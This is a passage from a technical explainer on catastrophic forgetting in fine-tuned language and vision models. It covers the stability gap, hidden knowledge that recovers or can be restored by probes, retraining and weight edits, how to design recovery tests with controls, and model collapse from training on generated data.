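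To settle the second question, researchers could train one base model on one set of prompts, with answers from a stronger model, the base model, or the model as it changes. They would test each source at a wide range of learning rates and compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task. If SFT on the stronger model's answers caused no more forgetting at low rates than the other sources, developers could skip sampling from the model they are training. If it caused more at every rate, the benefit would come from the on-policy data. The experiments should also use larger models. Thede and colleagues tried GRPO on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and found about as little average forgetting as with DPO, although some models got noticeably worse at following instructions and formats. Qwen3.5-397B, which Thomson Reuters adapted, is almost 30 times the size of the largest of these.

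## Can a lost ability come back on its own?

A model's score on an old task can fall sharply when new training begins and then rise again before the training ends. In most known cases, the training still included the old data, so the model could relearn what it had lost. Palit and colleagues found that the score partly recovered in one case even though the new training included none of the old data.

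### The stability gap

In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) made the first systematic study of such drops, which they called the stability gap. They trained small networks on a sequence of image-classification tasks. In Split-MNIST, for instance, a network learns to recognise the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. To limit forgetting, they used replay, drawing half of every batch from a store of old examples.

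When a network learns a series of tasks, researchers normally test it only at the end of each one. De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step and found that accuracy on the old tasks dropped sharply as soon as a new task began, then at least partly recovered.

They also proposed measures of worst-case performance. The average minimum accuracy takes the lowest accuracy on each old task since the network learned it, and averages these over the old tasks. Worst-case accuracy combines this with the accuracy on the current task:

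WC-ACC = (1/k) × current accuracy + (1 − 1/k) × average minimum accuracy

where k is the number of tasks so far. If a network scores 90% on its fifth task, and the low points of the other four average 50%, its worst-case accuracy is 58%. Windowed forgetting is the largest fall within a fixed number of consecutive tests, such as 10 or 100, and also works when the data don't divide into tasks.

On Split-MiniImagenet, which divides 100 kinds of object into 20 tasks, the network's final accuracy averaged 32.9%, but its average minimum accuracy was 0.5%, so it had failed almost completely at nearly every old task at some point. The gap was wider when tasks were less similar. When each new task rotated the same digits by a further 80 degrees instead of 10, final accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower, while average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

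De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by the size of the gradients. When a network has just learned the old tasks, the gradient of its loss on them is close to zero, so replayed examples hardly affect the first few steps and the new examples determine how the weights change. Once those steps have damaged performance on the old tasks, the gradient from the replayed examples grows and replay starts to repair the damage.

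Penalties have the same weakness. In elastic weight consolidation, the pull on a weight is λF(θ − θ*), which is zero until the weight has moved. The gradient of a KL penalty also starts at zero, because the model being trained is still identical to the original. The researchers found a stability gap with both kinds of penalty.

### Gaps with all the old data in training

In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) tested whether the gap comes from replaying too few old examples. They trained networks on all the data from every task so far, and the gap remained. On Domain CIFAR, where each task adds new kinds of object to the same 20 categories, the average minimum accuracy was 42.9% and the final accuracy was 52.4%.

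Since the training loss included every old example, the path that training took must have caused the drop. Earlier research suggests that a path along which the old loss stays low usually connects the weights before and after the new task, so a different optimiser might avoid the drop. Hess and colleagues tried gradient projection, which adjusts any step that would raise the old loss. For example, if the old gradient is (−3, 1), it changes a new gradient of (1, 2) to (0.7, 2.1), whose dot product with the old gradient is 0. With a limited store of old examples, one version raised the average minimum accuracy from 83.1% to 84.1% on rotated digits but lowered it from 33.2% to 7.2% on Domain CIFAR.

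*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports more success with an optimiser that briefly amplifies the network's responses when its predictions become uncertain. The optimiser reduced the stability gap on several image tests. The paper also cites evidence that momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, makes networks overshoot when the task changes. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that a gap can appear even when all tasks come from the same distribution.

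The gap doesn't always appear. Hess and colleagues saw no clear gap on Domain CIFAR when they trained with only one pass through each task's images. Yet the average minimum accuracy was 35.5% and the final accuracy 49.8%, a larger difference than in the runs with a gap. The networks were probably still improving on the old tasks, so their lowest accuracy came early. A low minimum is evidence of a gap only if accuracy was higher before it.

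Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in agents that learn to balance a pole. Each new task kept the physics and rewards but transformed the agent's readings of positions and speeds, roughly as rotating its sensors would. The agents kept practising all their earlier tasks in equal proportions. The researchers ran four RL algorithms with 50 random seeds each and tested the agents every 15 environment steps at the start of each task.

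With all four algorithms, scores on an earlier task fell sharply after at least one change of task, then recovered partly or completely. For two of them, agents whose weights were linearly interpolated between those from before and after training on the new task did nearly as well on the first task as the agents at either end. Training could therefore have followed a path that kept most of the first-task performance, but it didn't. The experiments used small networks on simple control problems, so we can't infer much from the size of the drops about RL on language models.

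### Continued pre-training of language models

In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) report a similar curve in language models. They continued pre-training OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on four medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above its original level. Its common-sense scores also fell and then began to recover. The model got steadily better at predicting encyclopedia text about medicine throughout, so it was learning the subject even as its medical test scores fell. The smaller TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical tests.

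Guo and colleagues suggest that the early training damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, which then returned. But they had selected their medical data from general web text, which probably resembled much of the original pre-training data, so the recovery may have been ordinary relearning. Because the tests were 5 billion tokens apart, performance could also have fallen much lower than the curve shows.

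Training for several passes on the best 5 billion tokens and using a data mixture similar to the original pre-training mixture shortened the drop. With 40% of the original training budget, these methods raised OpenLlama's average medical score from 36.2% to 40.7%.

### Recovery without the old data

To rule out relearning, Palit and colleagues used biographies of invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and each attribute has a list of 127 to 221 possible values. They split each list in half at random, then used one half for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 people in set B. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on both sets until it knew every fact.

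They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people, with no replay. In one version, set C, the new people's values came from both halves of each list, and the model slowly and steadily forgot both A and B. In the other, set B′, the values came only from B's half. Recall of B was mostly intact, but recall of A went through three phases:

- Collapse: recall of A fell quickly, before the model had learned the new facts.
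- Recovery: recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although no one from A appeared in the training data.
- Erosion: recall then declined slowly and did not return.

In a transformer with the usual feedforward layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. In the simpler version that the researchers used for most of their tests, recall fell further, to 12%. Even then, for 86% of the facts in A, the model still ranked the correct value above every other value in A's half of the list, so most of its errors came from now ranking values from the other half higher.

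### Why the old facts move together

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in the simplified model described earlier, an associative memory in which a layer of weights turns a fact's key into a hidden state. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets the size of the shared part. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds roughly to the wording of a question about someone's hometown, and the specific part to the person's name. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of any two different keys is about α.

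A normalization step rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a last layer, the readout, converts it into a score for every possible answer. Training on a new fact moves an old fact's state in proportion to the dot product of their keys, which is about α for every pair, so a step on all the new facts moves every old state by approximately

Δh = −η α × (average error of the new facts)

where the error of a fact is the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. Nothing in this formula depends on the particular old fact, so all the old states move in the same direction by the same distance.

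With set B′, the model at first spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves of the list, but all the correct answers are in B's half, so every error pushes the model towards that half. With set C, the pushes towards the two halves largely cancel.

The model also learns what the errors have in common much faster than it learns the individual answers. In the simulations, which used α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the common part of the errors affects every state with a weight of 0.5. A fact's own error affects its own state with a weight of 1/128, which is 64 times smaller.

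An invented example shows how the shift hides a fact. Suppose someone in set A comes from Oslo. Oslo and Lima are in A's half of the cities, and Cairo is in B's half. The model gives Oslo a score of 6, Lima 2 and Cairo 1. If the shift adds 6 to every city in B's half, Cairo's score rises to 7 and the model answers Cairo. But Oslo still scores higher than Lima, and if the shift goes away, the model will answer Oslo again.

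### Why the shift retreats

Normalization causes training to reverse the shift. If a new fact's hidden state has an individual part of length 1 and the model adds a shared shift of length 1 at right angles to it, the whole state has length √2. Rescaling the state to length 1 then shrinks the individual part to about 0.71. This helps early in fine-tuning, because the individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, these parts point to the right answers and the shift only weakens them, so training can lower the loss by reducing the shift. Because the old facts' states share the shift, it shrinks for them too.

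Palit and colleagues derive an equation for the length of the shift, s. Apart from a positive factor, its rate of growth is

σ × m_shared − s × m_individual

where σ is the length of the individual part. The margin m_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and m_individual measures the same for the individual parts. The shared direction can move a prediction into the right half of the list but can't pick the right value within it, so m_shared soon drops to about zero. The other term makes the shift grow while m_individual is negative and shrink once it is positive. Without normalization this term disappears, and in the simulations the old facts then never came back.

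Recovery is incomplete partly because the pull that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift remains. The readout also keeps a bias towards the new answers. In addition, training on each new fact slightly moves the old facts with similar keys, and nothing reverses these small movements, so they accumulate and cause the erosion. When the memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact.

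Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the erosion. When the researchers removed the shared part of every update during training, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the memory recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% after ordinary training. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50% at the low point, but only from 54% to 62% at the end.

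### Tests in trained models

The theory predicts that removing the shared shift should restore the old facts. To test this in the transformer, Palit and colleagues took all the facts in A about the same attribute, averaged the change in their answer scores, and subtracted this average from each fact's scores. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow erosion. In the version with feedforward layers, recall at the low point rose from 53% to 99%.

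Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point anywhere between step 34 and step 100, but the model always knew between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. The recovery therefore depends on how much of the new material the model has learned, as the theory predicts. But the percentage can vary. With 125 new people instead of 500, the model had learned 89% of the new facts before recall of A began to recover.

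Next they tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 real-world facts, 87% of which the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it on one of two sets of new facts. One set described invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. The other gave the manufacturers of real products for which the model couldn't already give the right answer. In both sets, the new answers began with different tokens from the old ones.

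Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, because the training documents taught the model to answer where it would previously have continued the sentence differently. Recall then fell with both kinds of new facts. It later partly recovered with the invented people but kept falling with the real products, even after the model had learned every new fact.

The old facts came in many phrasings, so the researchers couldn't average the shift over them and edited the weights instead. At several points in each run, they broke down the total change in each of 112 weight matrices into directions ranked by strength and removed the strongest one (the top singular direction). As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size. They tested the edited model, then continued training from the unedited weights.

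| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | With top direction removed | With random direction removed | New facts recalled | With top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

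Removing the top direction restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Removing the top direction also made the model forget many of the new facts. To check whether the edit had merely undone some of the training, the researchers compared each edited model with the unedited model at the point where it knew equally many new facts. For the real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%.

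Palit and colleagues think recovery failed with the real products because the products share something that helps predict the answers. For example, a car model probably comes from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps helping, m_shared stays above zero, and training does not push the model to remove the shift. The invented people's names give no such clue about their employers.

This explanation is plausible but is based on one pre-trained model, and the researchers acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways. They expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data. Even with the invented people, recall at step 400 was only 38%, down from 87% originally, and the edit shows that much of the missing knowledge was still hidden.

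If this is right, the developer in the running example shouldn't count on more legal training to bring back the 15 mathematics answers. Legal questions have similar subjects, vocabulary and style, and these similarities help predict the answers, so legal data are more like the data about real products than the data about invented people.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found a fast process and a slow one, but no recovery. The researchers trained small transformers on text from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models quickly stopped writing sentences with the omitted rules, but they could still interpret those rules in text they were given, and use them to predict what came next, for many times longer. The researchers saw a similar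 separation in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

The models stopped using a rule after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, and lost the ability to interpret it after a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the rate should therefore double the first period and quadruple the second. This is another reason to fine-tune slowly, because the model can finish adapting before much of the lasting damage occurs.

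### How often to test during training

Suppose the legal fine-tuning in the running example took 400 steps. A developer who tested only at the end couldn't distinguish these three invented histories, which all finish at 285 correct answers:

| Step | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss | 300 | 299 | 298 | 296 | 292 | 285 |
| Still recovering | 300 | 262 | 240 | 258 | 274 | 285 |
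| Recovered, now eroding | 300 | 255 | 280 | 296 | 293 | 285 |

If the model is still recovering, further training might help. If it recovered and has begun to decline again, the developer should consider the checkpoint from step 100, if it has learned enough law by then. If the loss has been gradual, more training will probably make it worse. A rising score can level off before it reaches 300, so the developer would have to continue the run to find out how much of the ability comes back.

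Tests that are too far apart miss the drop. In Split-MNIST, where each task took about 500 steps, De Lange and colleagues measured an average minimum accuracy of 73.0% when they tested after every step, 77.4% after every 10 steps and 91.3% after every 100. In OLMo 2 1B, the low point for the invented people came at step 80, so a first test at step 400 would have missed it.

It makes sense to save checkpoints often at the start, when sudden drops are most likely, and less often later. Pusch and colleagues followed a similar schedule when they tested an agent every 15 steps for its first 30,000 steps on a task and every 250 steps after that. Because a lower learning rate delays the low point, the developer should also track the score on the new task and keep testing frequently until the model has learned most of it.

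Frequent tests have to be quick, but small test sets exaggerate the worst case because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually below the model's true score. On Split-MNIST, De Lange and colleagues found windowed forgetting over 100 tests of 20.8% with the full test sets, 21.2% with 1,000 images per task and 27.8% with 100. In the earlier example, an unchanged model's score had a standard deviation of 5 questions between runs. If the developer tested that model 20 times, its lowest score would be about 291 on average. The developer should therefore look for a drop that lasts over neighbouring checkpoints, and retest the lowest checkpoint with new samples before trusting its score.

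Even a complete curve can't show that an ability is gone. With the real products, recall in OLMo 2 1B fell steadily and never recovered on its own, but removing one direction from each weight update brought back most of the lost facts.

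## How can one test whether a lost ability is still in the model?

In a recovery test, researchers try to restore a model's lost performance to find out whether the capability survived. Palit and colleagues' edit to OLMo 2 1B's weights was one such test. Other tests change the prompt, retrain the model a little, or read the answer from its internal state. Success is evidence that the capability survived only if the test could not have supplied it.

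### Changing the prompt

One test is to try a different prompt. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so any ability the new prompt brings out must already be in the model, unless the prompt explains how to do the task. The test assumes that the ability still works but the usual prompt no longer triggers it.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, first posted in 2023, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan propose that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. Their method, conjugate prompting, makes a prompt look less like the fine-tuning data while requiring the same skill. Since most fine-tuning data are in English, they translated prompts into other languages. This restored some of the models' in-context learning (picking up a task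 from examples in the prompt), which instruction tuning had weakened.

If a fine-tuned model fails a question in English but answers it correctly in French, that is convincing evidence that it still has the ability, because the translation gives no extra help with the answer. Success on a prompt with solved examples is weaker evidence, since the model may have learned the method from the examples.

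In the running example, a prompt that asks for written working might raise the tuned model's score from 285 to 300. But the base model needs to be tested with the new prompt too. If its score rises from 300 to 315, the gap is still 15, and the prompt has helped both models equally.

Trying many prompts also produces false recoveries, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. The developer should choose the prompt using one set of questions and measure the recovery on another.

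If no prompt works, the ability may be gone, or the developer may not have found the right prompt.

### Relearning time

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began the experimental study of memory in the 19th century by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, measured how much faster he could relearn a list than he had learned it the first time. The measure is called savings:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

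If a model needed 2,000 training steps to learn a skill and needs 300 to relearn it, the savings are (2,000 − 300)/2,000, or 85%. Savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did, and negative if it takes longer, which can happen if the model first has to unlearn a strong new habit.

In this test, saved time counts as evidence that some of the old skill remains, but some of the savings may come from other things the model has learned, such as how to read the questions and lay out an answer. If a similar model that never had the skill needs only 1,200 steps to learn it, the savings compared with that model are (1,200 − 300)/1,200, or 75%.

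For most abilities of a language model, the first learning time is unknown because the model learned them at some point during pre-training, so the developer has to use the comparison model's time in the formula. Both runs need the same learning rate, batch size and target score, because changing any of these changes the number of steps.

High savings suggest that part of the ability survived, but they don't show which part. The ability may also have survived when savings are low, since a model can have the knowledge and still take a long time to start using it.

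Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut found stronger evidence that lost learning can survive in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). They gave each connection in a network one weight that changed slowly and another that changed quickly and then decayed. After new learning had disrupted a set of old associations, retraining the network on only a few of them improved the others as well. If the associations are arbitrary, the retrained ones contain no information about the rest, so the rest must have survived in the network.

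### Retraining on half and testing the other half

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, applied the same logic to a language model. They generated biographies of 200,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and used some of them in three stages of training:

- The model first learned about 100,000 people from ordinary sentences.
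- It then learned to answer questions about the same people. This stage taught it to answer questions but added no new facts.
- Finally, it learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

In the first 150 of the last stage's 62,500 steps, accuracy on questions about the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. After retraining, checkpoints from those first 150 steps still answered nearly 100% of the held-out questions correctly, and the checkpoint from the end of the stage answered 96%.

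Retraining on half of the old questions is a lot of retraining, about 300,000 questions and answers. But it can hardly have taught the model the other half, because the researchers had assigned the attributes at random. Learning that one person studied nursing reveals nothing about another person's major. With 100 majors to choose from, a model without the facts would guess correctly about 1% of the time. For birthdays, it would be right about once in 67,000 attempts. (An employer's city is easier, since it follows from the employer.)

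The 10% accuracy after the fall counts an answer as correct if its first token is right, while the recovered 96% requires the whole answer to match. The stricter rule applies to the higher figure, so the difference in scoring cannot have created the recovery. With exact matching, final accuracy on questions about the old people was about 11% without retraining.

Zheng and colleagues call such a loss spurious forgetting. They distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to a given task, and express the relation as

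task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

The score is closer to the product of alignment and knowledge than to the sum that the plus sign implies, because a model that is perfectly aligned but knows none of the facts would still score close to zero. For example, a model that holds 96% of the facts and can use about one in nine of them gets 11% of the answers right.

To explain the drop in accuracy, the researchers compared the directions in which the weights moved at different stages. The first 150 steps on the new people moved the weights in nearly the same set of directions as the earlier question training, but the gradients of the old and new losses pointed in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that these steps undid the earlier alignment. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which are closest to the input.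 Freezing some of the bottom layers raised the final accuracy on the old people from 11% to 44% without any old data, and the model still learned the new people almost perfectly. Replaying 20% of the old data raised accuracy on the old people to 77%.

Recovering a capability shows that it is still in the model, but doesn't show why the model stopped expressing it. The 96% figure would be equally good evidence that the capability is present even if this explanation were wrong.

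Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that include specialist questions, code completion and mathematics. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero, then recovered while the model trained on later ones. A skill that returns during training on something else probably hadn't disappeared. But the researchers point out that TRACE's tasks may require overlapping knowledge, so a later task could have retaught part of an earlier one. They built the biographies to avoid this problem.

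The running example has the same difficulty, because a model trained on the percentage questions in one half of a mathematics test will get better at those in the other half. Retraining on an unrelated subject, such as history questions in the same format, avoids this problem.

### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states while leaving the model itself unchanged. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a list h of several thousand numbers. A linear probe turns this list into a probability, for instance that a proposed answer is correct:

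p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe adjusts only w and b. If the probe also works on new questions, h must contain the information it needs in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) says that a model has a capability over a set of inputs if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right output for all of them. The set of inputs matters because a model that has recovered short calculations may not have recovered long ones, just as an 8-bit adder gives wrong answers when the numbers are too large for it.

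In one study, researchers used small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. For some, they wrote a program that counts a particular letter and converted it into weights with a tool called Tracr. They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned the models to count a different letter, sometimes with data that allowed a shortcut. For example, if a model already counts a's and every string in the new data has exactly three more b's than a's, it can find the number of b's by counting a's as before and adding 3.

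Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually added a "wrapper" on top of an ability and rarely changed the ability underneath. When they removed a few weights or neurons, the old ability returned and the new one was lost. A linear probe could still recover the old outputs, and a little further training on part of the original data revived the ability. The three tests support one another because deleting a few weights supplies far less information than retraining does. However, the researchers deliberately used low learning rates, typically a tenth to a thousandth of the pre-training rate. Higher rates may do more damage to the underlying ability.

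Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to erase skills on purpose. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B and 21 tasks, each reduced to questions with two options. They first fine-tuned the model on correct answers, then on answers chosen at random. A model that has completely lost a skill should score 50%, so they measured the loss as

forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after random answers) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − 50%)

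If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, for example, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75.

The results varied widely between tasks. On ARC Easy, a test of school science, the model still answered about 85% of new questions correctly. On tasks where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, its answers to new questions became nearly random. Training on random answers to science questions could even damage this kind of judgment while leaving the model's performance on science intact.

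Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe on a late layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe did about as well after the random-answer training as before, even on tasks where the model's own answers were now no better than chance, so they conclude that the forgetting was shallow.

Some of the probe's accuracy may come from its own training rather than from an ability still in the model. The probe learned from up to 1,000 labelled questions per task, and the internal state of Llama 2 7B contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any labels on that few examples, so the researchers limited the size of its weights and tested it on new questions. Even then, a probe given a good general representation of two sentences might learn from the labelled examples to tell when one follows from the other.

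The comparison over time is more informative than the probe's accuracy at any one point. The information the probe relies on was already present after pre-training, and training on random answers didn't destroy it. But the first round of fine-tuning, which usually improved the model's own answers, hardly changed the probe's accuracy either. The probe therefore measures what information is available, some of which the model may be unable to use.

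A probe can also fail when the ability survives. Researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or trained the probe on too few examples, or the model may store the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Repairing the weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, restore abilities without any training data. They start from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix:

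change = tuned weights − base weights

The method splits the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix into directions, each with a strength (its singular value). It discards the weak directions and adds the rest back to the base weights. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths are 12, 5, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the median is 1, so the method keeps only the first two directions. It assumes that the new skill lies in a few strong directions and that the weak ones are mostly noise from training on small batches.

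They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks and tested each of the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least 3 percentage points and 55 had risen by at least 3. For the scores that fell, they measured the repair as

share healed = (repaired score − tuned score) / (base score − tuned score)

If a repair raised the score in the running example from 285 to 297, it would have recovered 12 of the 15 lost points, or 80%. On average, the method recovered 80.9% of the loss and kept 73.1% of the incidental gains. In the worst case, medical training had lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 87.6% of that loss, bringing the score back to about 82%.

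The repaired models also kept 97.3% of the tuned models' scores on the new tasks. This figure is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. If fine-tuning had raised a score from 80% to 85%, the original model would already have 94% of the tuned model's score.

The method builds on the base weights, which contain the old ability, so it can't show that the tuned model still had it. Discarding all the weight changes from fine-tuning would reverse any loss, even if fine-tuning had completely overwritten the ability. The method can test whether the new skill required the damage, and in these models most of the damage seems to have been avoidable.

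The damage isn't always in the same part of the change that fine-tuning makes to a model. Abro and Tahir repaired their models by keeping the strongest directions of that change, whereas Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest one.

In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the tuned weights unchanged and attach a small extra network, about 0.13% of the model's size. This network reads the model's internal states and adds a correction to the last state before the model outputs a token. A gate switches the correction on for general questions and off for questions from the new domain. To avoid training an extra network for every tuned model, the researchers trained a generator on repairs of nine models. The generator produces a repair for another model from the differences between that model's internal states and the base model's on 150 general prompts.

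They tested the repairs on models tuned from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for three domains that the generator had never seen. On average, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the tuned models' score on the new domains. According to the paper's detailed results, the tuned models reached about 82% of the base models' score on the general benchmarks before the repair, so the repair recovered roughly three fifths of the average loss.

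Some of the gains from repair can't be recovery, because the tuned model was already outscoring the base model before it was repaired. On ARC-Challenge, a harder science test, the base Qwen model scored 51.4%. A version tuned on reading comprehension scored 59.9%, and repairing it raised this to 70.4%. The researchers had trained their repairs on labelled examples for the same general benchmarks (with substitute data for one programming test), so the extra network probably learned part of the science test itself.

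Other results look more like recovery. Training Qwen on requests to a voice assistant lowered its score on MATH, a test of competition problems, from 39.3% to 0.0%, and the repair brought it back to 35.8%. It seems unlikely that such a small network learned to solve so many problems by itself, but the scores alone don't rule this out.

### A control that never had the ability

To find out how much a recovery test teaches, researchers can apply it to a model that never had the ability. If that model improves just as much, the test has shown nothing about survival. The right control depends on the test:

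| Test | Control |
|---|---|
| New prompt | The same prompt on a model that never had the ability |
| Relearning | The time a similar model takes to learn the ability from nothing |
| Held-out recovery | The same retraining, tested on facts the model never saw |
| Probe | The same probe on a model without the ability |
| Extra network | The same network trained without access to a model that had the ability |

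For facts, a control is easy to make. To test whether a model still remembers 1,000 old facts, a developer can invent 1,000 more of the same kind and leave them out of all training. If retraining on other facts raises recall of the old ones to 80%, but the model gets only 2% of the invented ones right, then guessing and learning the facts during retraining explain very little of the recovery. Zheng and colleagues had a similar control available, because they also ran their recovery test on pre-training checkpoints, the earliest of which had learned few of the facts.

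For a general skill such as mathematics, a comparison model is much harder to find, because few large models lack the skill but otherwise resemble the base model. An early pre-training checkpoint knows less mathematics, but it is also worse at reading the questions, which would slow its learning and make the savings look too high. Training a model from scratch on text without mathematics would give a cleaner comparison, but at full size it would cost far more than the fine-tuning under study. Developers can do this with small models, though the result may not carry over to large ones.

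The base model is a useful second control because it is always available and shows how much a test improves a model that has lost nothing. Suppose the developer trains the same kind of extra network for the base model and the tuned one. If the base model rises from 300 to 310 correct answers and the tuned model from 285 to 309, the gap shrinks from 15 questions to 1. The tuned model's gain of 24 would overstate the recovery, since 10 of those questions may reflect what the network taught both models. Even the closing of the gap could be new learning, and the developer can check this only by running the same test on a model that never had the ability.

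### When a recovery fails

A failed recovery shows only that the method used didn't work. Zheng and colleagues also tried to restore the old facts by subtracting part of the weight change from early in the training on new people. Across many combinations of checkpoint and strength, the best compromise brought accuracy on the old facts to only 31%, or 23% when the model also had to answer more than 99% of the questions about the new people correctly. Someone who tried only this method might have concluded that most of the old facts were gone, yet retraining the same kind of model recovered 96% of the held-out ones.

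When several methods fail to recover an ability, the evidence of a real loss is stronger if the methods rely on different assumptions. A developer could try prompts in several forms, retraining on an unrelated subject, and probes at several layers. Each method should first be shown to work on a model whose loss is known to be reversible, such as one trained for a few steps to give answers without any working. If a method restores that model's score but not the legal model's, the failure is better evidence that the legal model has lost the ability. The savings test can then show whether the legal model relearns the mathematics any faster than a model that never knew it.

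## What is model collapse and why does it happen?

Model collapse happens because whatever one generation's model fails to reproduce is missing from the next model's training data, and each model also adds errors of its own.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe the loop with a formula. Let p₀ be the distribution of the original human data, pᵢ the distribution of the data at generation i, and p_θ the distribution of a model trained on those data. The next dataset then comes from

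pᵢ₊₁ = α p_θ + β pᵢ + γ p₀

where α is the share that the new model generates, β the share reused from the previous dataset, γ the share of original data, and the three add up to 1. Their mathematical results assume that α = 1, so each model learns only from its immediate predecessor. (The article first stated this condition wrongly, and the team fixed it in an *Author Correction* (2025).)

### The OPT-125m experiment

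Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop using OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. OPT-125m started with a perplexity of 115 on the test articles. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered it to 34, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

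The researchers then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, had it continue the same original blocks, and repeated the process through generation 9. They ran the experiment with five random seeds.

In one version, the later models were trained on no real articles. Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must be the rise in perplexity, because their graph runs from about 35 to 60. The later models were therefore much worse than the first but much better than OPT-125m before fine-tuning, so they had still learned something about the articles from generated text.

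In the other version, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and perplexity stayed between about 32 and 42. This version also used ten training epochs instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

The generated text also got worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of revival architecture. The generation 5 model wrote a long list of languages, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether this repetition caused the collapse, the researchers penalised repeated phrases. The models then chose less suitable continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

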